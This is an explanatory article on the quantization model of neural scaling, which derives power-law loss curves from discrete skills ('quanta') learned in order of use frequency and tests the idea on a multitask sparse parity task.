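# The quantization model of neural scaling: discrete skills learned in order of frequency

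## Smooth loss curves and sudden abilities: what the model tries to explain

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of why neural networks improve as they grow larger and train on more data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, each of which the network has either learned or not. They named these units quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in packets. Engineers also use "quantization" to mean low-precision arithmetic, which is unrelated.

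The theory tries to reconcile two observations. A language model's average error falls smoothly and predictably with scale. Yet small models often completely lack specific abilities that larger models have, such as adding three-digit numbers.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It reads the tokens so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make that token more probable. Each change is one training step and usually draws on a large batch of predictions. Each prediction, with its context and correct answer, is a training sample, so a document of a thousand tokens yields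 about a thousand samples.

The score is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p, measured in bits for base-2 logarithms and in nats for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is 1 bit (0.69 nats) if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, 3 bits (2.08 nats) if it gave 1/8, and zero if it gave 1. Researchers plot the average loss over a large body of text.

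In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains the unit through file sizes. The loss on a token, in bits, is the least space needed to record the token for a reader who has the same model, so a better predictor is a better compressor. AI companies still use loss to guide their work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a common measure of progress across developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses raw text.

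No model can bring the loss on real text to zero, because the words so far rarely settle the next one. After "She was born in" a great many continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor could only spread its probability over them in the right proportions. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the loss that would remain the irreducible loss, and everything above it the reducible loss. They fitted their measurements with the formula

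L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^(α_x)

where x is the model size, the amount of data or the amount of computation, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and x₀ and α_x are constants chosen to match the data. The split itself is exact. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the loss of any model equals the entropy of the data (its built-in unpredictability) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. The empirical discovery is the shape of the second term, which shrinks as a power of x. For images of 8 by 8 pixels Henighan and colleagues put the floor at about 3.12 nats per token. For language they could not estimate it, even with results from the largest models of the day.

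### Reading an exponent off a plot

A quantity follows a power law when it is proportional to a fixed power of another quantity. For loss and the number of parameters N, that means L ∝ N^(−α_N). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = constant − α_N log N

which is the equation of a straight line. On axes where each step multiplies the value by ten (log-log axes), a power law is a line of slope −α_N, and the exponent is simply how steeply the line falls.

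The best-known exponents come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. With plenty of data, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent α_N of about 0.076. With large models and limited data, it fell as a power of the number of tokens, and the exponent α_D was about 0.095.

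Their fitted formula gives a loss of 2.83 nats at 100 million parameters and 2.38 nats at a billion. The base-10 logarithms of those losses are 0.452 and 0.376, so this tenfold increase in parameters lowers the line by 0.076, which is the exponent.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%. Doubling the data cuts it by about 6%. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many, if the power law held that far.

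The power law cannot hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) noted that the loss must have a floor above zero, but they fitted the whole loss without one and saw no sign that their models were getting near it. This matters when comparing exponents, because a fit that omits a real floor gives a gentler slope than the reducible loss actually has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that slopes differ between experimental regimes, and treats the law as a local description of measurements, not a universal theorem. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Their plot shows loss by release date, and developers change their methods between releases, so it does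 not test the power law in parameters, but it does show that the 2020 constants reveal little about the pace of progress.

### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that a smooth curve of this kind would not lead one to expect. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

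Arithmetic is the clearest example of a sudden ability. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The score jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. GPT-3 could do four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 failed at every size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Some had blamed the model's design, but Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters with no major design change.

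Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds. They also measured cross-entropy loss instead of accuracy on six of the emergent tasks, and found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still at chance. Other researchers have since built on this observation to argue that emergence is an artefact of the metric. Wei and colleagues thought the choice of metric was an incomplete explanation, because performance also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where a model cannot be partly right.

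### A sudden change inside one training run

Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Sudden changes also occur while a single model is training, and in one case researchers know what forms inside the network when the change happens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads let the model draw on earlier positions in the text while it predicts the next token. One kind of attention head, the induction head, helps the model continue sequences that have already appeared. Suppose a story has mentioned the surname Dursley, which the model reads as the three tokens D, urs and ley, and the text has just reached another D. The induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier D and raises the probability of urs. The induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position a record of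 the token before it. Without that record, the induction head could not find the token that came after the earlier D. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for a large model is the first 1 or 2% of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using their context. The paper measures this as the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a passage and the loss on the 500th, which grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The average loss curve had a small bump in this window, the only place in training where it departed from its steady flattening.

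Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, especially for the large models, which had as few as 15 snapshots to compare. Two interventions strengthen the case for small models. One-layer models cannot normally build the two-part mechanism, and they never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer sufficed, one-layer models did improve at using context, and deeper models improved earlier. They also removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, which eliminated almost all of those models' ability to learn from context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point, not that its formation produced the ability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to an answer with a miniature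 transformer whose training reduces to 19 quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. Its experiments tied the drop in loss to the growth of those three, and training them alone produced much the same drop.

Some mechanisms develop slowly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked two kinds of attention head in Pythia, a family of openly available models. Induction heads strengthened sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training.

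### How jumps could add up to a smooth curve

Olsson and colleagues also point out that the loss curve averages millions of separate curves, one for each token. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the loss on the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys" fell steeply while induction heads were forming. The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose because the model had begun to predict "Dursley" again after "Mrs". The change was visible in the average only because it affected so many tokens. They think learning arithmetic would have only a microscopic effect on the average.

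So an ability's effect on the average loss depends on how often it is needed to predict text, and such frequencies can be very unequal. Word counts are the classic example. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American prose from 1961, "the" makes up about 7% of the text, "of" about 3.6% and "and" about 2.9%. Under Zipf's law, the word of rank r occurs roughly 1/r times as often as the most common word. This is a power law, so on a plot of frequency against rank with logarithmic axes, the words fall near a straight line of slope −1.

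If a vocabulary of 50,000 words obeyed the law exactly, a learner who knew the 100 most common words would recognize about 46% of the words in running text. Knowing the first 1,000 would raise this to about 66%, and the first 10,000 to about 86%. Each further 20 percentage points requires knowing ten times as many words.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the induction-head paper, proposed the general idea in August 2022. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) studied small networks that memorise their training examples and then, much later, abruptly learn the general rule, a phenomenon called grokking. In a section marked as speculation, Nanda conjectured that large models consist of many circuits (small internal mechanisms like the induction head and its partner) and that each circuit forms suddenly. The smooth loss curve would then be the sum of many small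 drops at different times.

He expected the drops to be sudden because the parts of a circuit are of little use without one another. At first, training barely strengthens any of them, but as each part improves, the others become more useful, and the whole circuit forms faster. He also had small-scale evidence from a network learning to add five-digit numbers, which showed a separate drop for each digit of the answer.

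That is weak evidence for a claim about large models, as Nanda acknowledged. An earlier result that might seem to count against him is compatible with jumps on single tokens. Henighan and colleagues had found that the loss on individual images fell with model size in the same way as the average over all images. Each image consisted of between 192 and 3,072 tokens, so its loss was already an average over many predictions, which could have hidden jumps on single tokens.

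Many small drops in loss at scattered times add up to a smooth curve under almost any schedule, but only particular schedules produce a power law. Nanda suggested that scaling laws might follow from statistical properties of the distribution of circuits, but did not specify which. Michaud and colleagues specified one the following year. They assumed that the frequency with which each quantum is needed to predict text falls off with its rank as a power law, as word frequencies do, and that networks learn the most used quanta first. A power law for the average loss then follows in a few lines of algebra. They also extended the idea from training time to scale, so that a larger network, or one trained on more data, learns quanta further down the same ranked list.

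## The quanta hypothesis and how it produces a power law

Michaud and colleagues divide the quanta hypothesis into three conjectures. QH1 is about what there is to learn, QH2 is about the order in which networks learn it, and QH3 is about how often each piece is useful. Deriving a power law in model size or data from these conjectures requires further assumptions.

### The three conjectures

According to QH1, many natural prediction problems break down into separate facts, computations and skills that a model must learn to lower its loss. Each of these is a quantum, which the paper defines as "an indivisible computational module". A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. A network's loss depends only on which quanta it has.

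The case for QH1 starts from the fact that people use knowledge and reasoning when they write, so a model that predicts their text has to reproduce some of both. For example, it needs some physics to continue a conversation between two physicists. It also needs to be able to add to continue "2534 + 7261 =", because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and memorising all their sums would waste most of a network's capacity.

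This is a good reason to think that prediction takes many different skills, but a much weaker reason to think that networks learn each skill all at once, or that the same fixed list of skills applies to every network. Michaud and colleagues supported those two points with research on the insides of networks, such as the discovery that induction heads form abruptly and recur in models of different sizes. They still thought that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

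The comparison with Planck extends only to this discreteness. His packets of energy are so small that a swinging pendulum seems to lose energy continuously, and tiny drops in loss could blend into a smooth curve in the same way. But packets of energy at one frequency are identical, so counting them gives the energy, whereas quanta of knowledge differ from one another and some matter far more than others.

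Under QH2, some quanta lower the average loss more than others, which gives them an order from most to least useful. Michaud and colleagues call this ordered list the Q Sequence. A network with room for only a hundred quanta gets the lowest loss by learning the first hundred, so an optimally trained network should learn quanta in this order. Scaling up only lets it learn more of the list.

Under QH1 alone, a network's knowledge is a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each quantum it has learned, so a thousand quanta would allow 2^1000 different strings. Under QH2, the string is always a run of ones followed by zeros, so the number of learned quanta, n, is enough to determine the loss.

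The hypothesis assumes that quanta are independent. If usefulness alone determines the order in which quanta are learned, no quantum can depend on another that comes later in the list. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a graph of skills that build on one another might be more realistic.

QH3 is the hypothesis that the use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. A quantum's use frequency is the fraction of training samples on which it helps prediction. The 2023 derivation assumes this power law.

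### Samples that depend on one quantum or on several

Adding up the loss also requires knowing how many quanta affect each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call a sample monogenic if the model's performance on it depends on one quantum, and polygenic if it depends on several. The terms come from genetics, where cystic fibrosis is a monogenic trait because it depends on a single gene, and human height is polygenic because it depends on many.

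Predicting a token that completes a repeated string of random characters might require only the induction mechanism, which would make the token monogenic. Predicting the next word of a detective novel could benefit from grammar, a memory for names and some idea of the plot. Polygenicity is a matter of degree, since the number of quanta that help predict a token may range from two to hundreds.

The derivation assumes that every sample is monogenic, so samples can be grouped by quantum and the loss averaged over the groups. But Michaud and colleagues judged from the losses of the Pythia models that most tokens in real text are polygenic, if the hypothesis is right at all.

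The same power law follows if several quanta bear on a token and each lowers its loss by a fixed amount, whatever else the network has learned, because the average reductions still add up. Interactions between quanta would break this addition. If the loss on a token falls only when the network has learned two particular quanta, neither has a separate benefit to add.

### From use frequencies to a power law

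Let p_k be the use frequency of the k-th quantum in the list. QH3 sets

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1), with α > 0

where ζ, the Riemann zeta function, stands for the sum 1 + 2^(−(α+1)) + 3^(−(α+1)) + … Dividing by this sum makes the frequencies add up to 1. If α were zero or less, the sum would be infinite and no endless list could have these frequencies. With α = 0.5, the most used quantum bears on 38% of samples, the next on 14% and the hundredth on 0.04%.

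Suppose the average loss on the samples belonging to a quantum is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. Michaud and colleagues assume in their main derivation that a and b are the same for every quantum. This also removes an ambiguity in QH2. A quantum's usefulness is its use frequency times the reduction in loss per use, so if that reduction is constant, the most useful quanta are the most frequently used ones.

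A network that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of

L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because all the frequencies add up to 1, this equals

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The first term, a, is the irreducible loss L∞, which would remain even if the network learned every quantum. The reducible loss is (b − a) times the fraction of samples whose quantum the network has not learned.

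An integral gives a close approximation to that share. The area under k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

L_n − L∞ ≈ [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] n^(−α)

The reducible loss is therefore a power law in the number of learned quanta, with exponent α. For α = 0.5, the integral overstates the true sum by about 2.5% at n = 10 and by 0.25% at n = 100, so a log-log plot of the loss is straight almost from the start. A network that has learned the first 100 quanta would lack the quantum it needs on 7.6% of samples, and one that has learned the first 400 would lack it on 3.8%.

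The exponent falls from α + 1 to α because the reducible loss adds up the contributions of all quanta after rank n, and the total frequency of those quanta is about n/α times p_n. When α is small, this tail holds a large share of the samples. At α = 0.083, roughly the value for language models, the first thousand quanta cover only 46% of samples, the first million 70%, and the first billion 83%.

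### When some quanta save more loss than others

It is convenient but hard to believe that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the samples where it applies, and Michaud and colleagues tried two alternatives in an appendix. Both start from a network that predicts tokens from their overall frequencies and ignores context. If each quantum is the skill of predicting one particular token, the loss on that token before learning is b_k = −log p_k, which is higher for rarer tokens.

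In one version, learning a quantum makes the prediction perfect, so that a_k = 0. Rare quanta then save more loss per use than common ones, and the formula gains an extra term:

L_n ≈ A n^(−α) + B n^(−α) log n

where A and B are constants that depend only on α. Michaud and colleagues note that one can ignore the logarithm when n is very large. For small α, that takes a strikingly large n. At α = 0.083 and a million learned quanta, the formula gives a local slope of about −0.048. At a billion quanta the slope is about −0.055, and it comes within 10% of −0.083 only at around 10^46. Over the range of any real experiment the curve would look nearly straight, and someone who took its slope for α would get the use frequencies wrong.

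In the other version, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor F, so that a_k = −log(F p_k). The saving is then log F for every quantum, however rare, and the result is a pure power law plus a constant:

L_n ≈ [log F / (α ζ(α+1))] n^(−α) + constant

F can be at most ζ(α+1), which is about 12.6 at α = 0.083, because the probability of the most common token cannot exceed 1.

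So the power law requires the saving b_k − a_k to be roughly independent of rank, though b_k and a_k can each vary freely. If the saving grew with rank as k^δ, with δ smaller than α, the exponent would drop to α − δ.

### From quanta to parameters

Nobody can count the quanta in a language model, but whoever trains it knows its number of parameters, dataset size and number of training steps. Relating n to each of these quantities takes a separate assumption.

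For parameters, suppose that data and training time are plentiful and only the size of the network limits what it can learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and

L(N) − L∞ ∝ (N/C)^(−α) ∝ N^(−α)

The parameter exponent α_N is therefore α itself.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which presents a 7-billion-parameter language model that combines attention with recurrent layers, shows that the power law still holds if the number of parameters each quantum needs varies at random around a fixed mean. The mean affects the height of the curve but not its slope. An architecture that halved the mean would have room for twice as many quanta, which at α = 0.083 would cut the reducible loss by about 6% at every model size.

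*Olmo Hybrid* uses this model to argue that a more expressive architecture should need fewer resources to reach a given loss, but should not have a larger scaling exponent. The measured exponents of the hybrid and an ordinary transformer were indistinguishable, as predicted. This is a weak test, since the 95% interval for the transformer's parameter exponent ran from 0.14 to 0.34.

If rarer skills need more parameters, a model would scale more slowly than its use frequencies alone suggest. When the k-th quantum needs a number of parameters proportional to k^γ, the first n quanta together need a number proportional to n^(γ+1), and the parameter exponent falls from α to α/(γ+1).

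### From quanta to data and training steps

A large network that makes many passes over a fixed set of D samples is limited instead by the data, which may contain too few examples of a rare quantum. Michaud and colleagues assume that the network learns a quantum only if at least τ training examples use it. They took the idea of a threshold from grokking, where networks learn the general rule only if the dataset is large enough.

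About D·p_k of the samples use quantum k. The last quantum the network can learn is the one for which D·p_n = τ, and since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)),

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

Putting this into the power law for n gives

L(D) − L∞ ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

so the data exponent α_D is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α. Each new quantum is rarer than the last, and the network has to see more text to meet it τ times. With α = 0.5 and τ = 10, a million samples would be enough for about 1,100 quanta. Eight million would be enough for about 4,500, which is only four times as many.

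If the network sees each sample once, it may instead run out of training time. Every step averages the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, over a batch of samples. A quantum that bears on one sample in a thousand contributes to only a thousandth of that average, so its learning could well be slow. Michaud and colleagues assume that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k. If the most used quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T·n^(α+1), and after S steps the network has learned

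n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1))

quanta. The step exponent α_S is then α/(α+1), the same as the data exponent.

This is a guess about how training works, and none of the three conjectures implies it. It also requires the network to make progress on all the quanta at the same time. If the network finished each one before starting the next, the learning times would add up and the exponent would be α/(α+2).

In this model, when parameters and data are both limited, the scarcer one determines n. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces this sharp switch between the two limits with a smooth formula that combines them.

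### How much scale it takes to halve the loss

With α = 0.5, a model with four times the parameters can learn four times as many quanta, and its reducible loss halves because 4^(−0.5) is one half. The data exponent is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Since 8^(−1/3) is also one half, halving the reducible loss takes eight times the data or eight times the training steps.

Language models improve far more slowly with scale. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083 on Pythia, which means that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many parameters. The data exponent would be 0.077, so halving the loss would take about 8,500 times as much data.

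The factor for data is exactly twice the factor for parameters in both examples, and in the model this holds for every α because 1/α_D = 1 + 1/α. The model therefore predicts that loss should fall more steeply with parameters than with data, which one can check without knowing anything about quanta. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents in the opposite order, though Michaud and colleagues considered the published measurements too messy to settle the question.

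### Hutter's model, in which one example is enough

The argument about data predates the quanta hypothesis. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law in the amount of data with a small exponent. Standard theory for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters gives exponents of 1/2 or 1, far larger than those researchers had measured on large networks. Hutter suspected that small exponents require data of unlimited complexity.

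In his model every input is one item from an endless list, much as a word is an item from a vocabulary. Item i turns up with probability θ_i and always has the same correct label. The learner memorises each labelled item it meets, so it makes mistakes only on items it has never seen. The chance that item i is still new after D samples is (1 − θ_i)^D, and the expected error on the next sample is

E(D) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D

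If θ_i is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), this error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), which is the data exponent that Michaud and colleagues later derived for quanta.

Hutter also tried other distributions. When all m items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). When there are infinitely many items and their probabilities shrink exponentially, the error falls as 1/D, a power law whose exponent of 1 is far too large. Among these cases, only power-law frequencies, which QH3 assumes, produce the small exponents that researchers observe.

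*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a similar contrast for data generated by nested rules. If the rules are equally common, the learner can infer all of them once the training set passes a critical size, and the error curve is a single S-shaped drop. Unequal frequencies would spread many such drops into a smooth decline.

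Hutter also tested the theory on a real text, the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection for testing compression software. A power law fitted the error reasonably well at first. With more data, the error fell faster than the power law because the text has a limited vocabulary and the learner was running out of new words. The same would happen to a language model nearing the end of a finite list of quanta.

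### What a higher threshold changes

Hutter's learner needs only one example of each item, which corresponds to τ = 1 in the quantization model. Raising τ does not change the exponent, but it multiplies the data needed to reach a given loss by about τ and makes the order of learning more regular.

The number of examples of a quantum in a random training set varies by roughly the square root of its expected value. Suppose one example is enough to learn a quantum (τ = 1). A quantum with one expected example has a 37% chance of being absent from the data, and one with three expected examples has a 5% chance. A quantum with only 0.1 expected examples has about a 10% chance of appearing. Whether the network learns a given quantum therefore depends on chance across a wide range of the frequency ranking.

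At τ = 100, a quantum with 130 expected examples reaches the threshold more than 99% of the time, and one with 70 almost never does. The picture in QH2, where a network has learned every quantum down to rank n and none below it, is accurate only if τ is large.

Michaud and colleagues counted this as an advantage over Hutter's model, which they described as giving a power law in expectation but with high variance. Hutter had worked out the variance himself, and it is a smaller problem than their description suggests. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so in one run the noise is much larger than the expected error. The average error over all predictions so far is much steadier and follows the same power law, and its scatter relative to its mean shrinks as D^(−1/(2α+2)). Hutter concluded that with enough data a single run is sufficient.

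Michaud and colleagues also went further than Hutter by extending the argument to the number of parameters, which he had left out, and by looking for signs of the mechanism in real language models. Hutter called his model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, though he believed it captured a true reason for the scaling laws.

The most unrealistic feature of Hutter's model is that the learner cannot generalise. Seeing one sum doesn't help it with any other, whereas a network with a quantum for addition can do sums that weren't in its training data. Hutter considered dividing all possible inputs in advance into groups of sufficiently similar cases. The learner could then treat each group as one item, and his analysis would nearly apply. But he thought it more plausible that the right division depends on how much data the learner has seen, which would change the scaling.

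QH1 in effect assumes he is wrong on this point. The quanta correspond to the cells, and the derivation works only if the list of quanta stays the same as the network grows. If a larger network relearns arithmetic in a different form, or merges twenty narrow rules into one broad one, then n no longer counts the same things at different scales.

### Other routes to the same curve

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, arrives at the same mathematics from a general theory of learning that covers telegraph operators and aircraft factories as well as neural networks. He defines the level of learning as the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation it meets. In the simplest case, the learner masters a situation after one encounter and never forgets it, and Hutter's formula gives the probability of meeting an unmastered situation. The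 learning curve is then exponential if all situations are equally common, and a power law with the same exponent as before if their frequencies follow a power law.

Novikov takes this to mean that the shape of a learning curve depends mostly on the environment and less on the learner. His model has the same limitation as Hutter's. It treats each situation as either mastered or not, and assumes that practice on one doesn't help with another.

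He also shows that a power law can arise without power-law frequencies. Suppose all situations are equally common, but the learner's chance of mastering a new one shrinks as a power of the share still unmastered. The unmastered share then falls as a power of time. He counts three mechanisms whose learning curves have indistinguishable shapes, and concludes that one cannot infer a learner's internal structure from its learning curve.

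A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore weak evidence for the quanta hypothesis. QH1 to QH3 would produce one, but so would mechanisms without quanta. A stronger test has to break the average loss down by skill and check whether a network learns each skill abruptly, starting with the most frequently used.

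## An artificial task where the mechanism can be watched: multitask sparse parity

There is no list of the skills needed to predict text, so nobody can check directly whether a language model learns the most used ones first. Michaud and colleagues therefore invented a task, multitask sparse parity, in which they chose the skills and their frequencies.

### How the task works

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In a sparse parity problem, a network reads a long string of random bits and must give the parity of a small, fixed subset of them. The network has to work out from examples which bits belong to the subset. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) had already used this problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* to study sudden improvements during training.

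Michaud and colleagues put many such problems into one dataset. Each input begins with a row of control bits, one for each subtask. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines which subtask applies. The remaining bits are random task bits, and each subtask has its own hidden subset of them.

Take a small version with three subtasks and six task bits. Suppose that subtask 1 uses the first, fourth and fifth task bits, and subtask 2 uses the first, third and sixth. The same task bits can then have different answers:

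| Control bits | Task bits | Values of the relevant bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101101 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 101101 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help a network predict their parity. A network that had identified two of the three relevant bits would still be guessing, because the third is as likely to be 1 as 0. Its loss on that subtask would be 1 bit, falling to almost zero once it solved the subtask.

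The main experiment had 500 subtasks, each using a subset of three of the 100 task bits, so each subtask had 161,700 possible subsets. The frequency of the i-th subtask was proportional to i^(−(α+1)), with α = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of samples, the hundredth 0.05% and the last 0.006%.

This design guarantees much of what the quanta hypothesis assumes. The skills are separate, every sample is monogenic, and the use frequencies follow a power law. But the networks could still have improved gradually on all the subtasks at once, or learned them in an order unrelated to frequency. The number of subtasks learned could also have depended on parameters, data and training steps differently from how the derivation assumes.

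### Many sudden drops under a smooth average

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU neurons, or about 6,000 to 300,000 parameters in total. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 fresh samples. A typical batch contained about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and one example of the rarest. To study the effect of data, they instead fixed the network's size and trained it repeatedly on sets of 10,000 to 5 million samples.

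On each subtask, the loss stayed near 1 bit for a while and then dropped to almost zero. The loss on frequent subtasks generally dropped first. The mean loss fell smoothly because the drops came at different times. Scaling up the network or the training set had a similar effect. Networks learned each subtask once their size or the amount of training data passed a rough threshold.

The mean loss in this task, measured in bits, is roughly the share of samples that belong to unsolved subtasks. A network that had solved only the ten most common subtasks would have a mean loss of about 0.27 bits. Solving the next 90 would reduce it to about 0.06.

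The curve for network size was noisier than the curve for data. Michaud and colleagues suggested that a network's random starting weights might influence which subtasks it learns. Their data experiments would have hidden this effect, because every run used the same random seed.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a scaling law in the way the quanta hypothesis describes, at least on data with the right structure, but it can't show that text has that structure.

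### The exponents do not match the predictions

The loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and steps, but the exponents often differed from the theory's predictions, most clearly for training steps. With α = 0.4, the theory predicts a step exponent α_S of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Halving the loss therefore took about 4.7 times as many steps, rather than the predicted factor of about 11.

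One reason is that the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss was below 0.1 bits. They found that learning time was roughly proportional to p^(−0.81), where p is the subtask's frequency, rather than to 1/p as they had assumed. A subtask ten times rarer than another took only about 6.5 times as long to learn.

They explained the steeper curve this way, but a calculation not in their paper suggests that this accounts for only part of the gap. If learning time is proportional to p^(−0.81), the n-th subtask takes a time proportional to n^(1.4 × 0.81), or about n^1.13. The step exponent is then 0.4/1.13, or about 0.35, which is roughly two fifths of the way from 0.29 to 0.45.

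The length of the list also matters. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, whereas this task has 500. After a network has learned the first n subtasks, the remaining loss is approximately proportional to

n^(−0.4) − 500^(−0.4)

The loss is 0.398 − 0.083 = 0.315 at n = 10 and 0.158 − 0.083 = 0.075 at n = 100. It falls by a factor of 4.2 while n grows tenfold, so the average slope is about 0.62 instead of 0.40. (This calculation is also not from the 2023 paper.) Hutter saw the same effect when his learner began to run out of new words in a book.

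Combining the finite list with the observed learning times gives a step exponent of 0.62/1.13, or about 0.55, over this range. This exceeds the measured 0.45, so the two effects together are large enough to explain the discrepancy. They do not predict the measured value exactly, because the curve steepens as the list runs out and the slope depends on which part of it is fitted.

Michaud and colleagues also repeated the experiments with other values of α and found that the exponents for data and parameters deviated from the predictions. When α was small, the data exponent α_D was well above the predicted α/(α+1). They suspected that early stopping caused this. A network that trains repeatedly on the same samples can begin to overfit, which worsens its performance on new samples, so they recorded each network's loss when its mean loss on new samples was lowest. At that point, the network had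 often not yet learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they counted every subtask a network eventually learned, including those learned after the stopping point, the number grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts.

The finite list could again be part of the explanation. By the same arithmetic, it raises the slope between n = 10 and n = 100 from 0.20 to 0.49 when α is 0.2, but only from 1.00 to 1.09 when α is 1. So the loss exponent would be too high mainly at small α, even if the number of subtasks learned followed the theory exactly.

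The parameter exponent α_N is harder to explain. It was smaller than α when α was small, and larger when α was large. A finite list of subtasks can only make the curve steeper, so at small α the number of subtasks learned must have grown more slowly than the number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues speculated that increasing a network's size might make it easier or harder to optimise, in addition to increasing its capacity.

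Even in a task designed to satisfy the hypothesis, the exponents can differ from the predicted ones by half or more. In language models, either a similar mismatch or a close match would therefore be only weak evidence about whether quanta exist.

### A model with an exact solution

Michaud and colleagues only assumed the 1/p learning time. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived it from a simplified model of a network learning the same task.

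Unlike a real network, the model starts with a function for each of the most frequent skills. The k-th function gives the correct parity, coded as +1 or −1, on inputs from subtask k and zero on all other inputs. Training only adjusts how strongly each function contributes to the output. The strength of function k is the product of two trainable numbers, a_k and b_k, which imitate the two layers of a network.

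No input activates more than one skill function, so the model learns each skill independently. Nam and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the squared error, which makes the equations easier to solve. Let r be the strength of a skill as a fraction of its correct value, so that r = 0 means the model ignores the skill and r = 1 means it has learned it perfectly. With plentiful data and very small training steps, r changes at the rate

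dr/dt = c p_k r(1 − r)

where p_k is the skill's frequency and c is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the size of the target output. If r starts at a small value r₀, the solution is

r(t) = 1 / [1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−c p_k t)]

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because a_k and b_k are both small and each one's gradient is proportional to the other. As one grows, the other grows faster. Growth slows again near r = 1, where little error remains to correct.

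Frequency and time appear in the solution only as the product p_k t. A skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly, so the time to learn it is proportional to 1/p_k, as the quantization model assumes.

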